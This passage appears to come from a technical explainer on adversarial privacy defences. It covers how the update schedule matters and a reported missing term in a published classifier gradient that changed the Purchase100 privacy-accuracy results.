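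The effect of the update schedule varies, so it is worth testing. Switching players every step instead of every ten made little difference in AdvGRPO, but extra classifier steps clearly did harm in Balcan and colleagues' digit experiment.

The update rule also needs checking. Kaplan and colleagues found that the published gradient for the classifier left out a term in the stated objective, which measures how well the attack model recognises reference data, a second dataset the defence uses for comparison. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, the published rule kept attacks on the reference data below 51% accuracy, little better than guessing. When they restored the missing term, none of the models they trained on Purchase100 met a 51% limit. The two rules gave different trade-offs between accuracy and the privacy of each dataset, although both were supposed to solve the same min-max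 problem.
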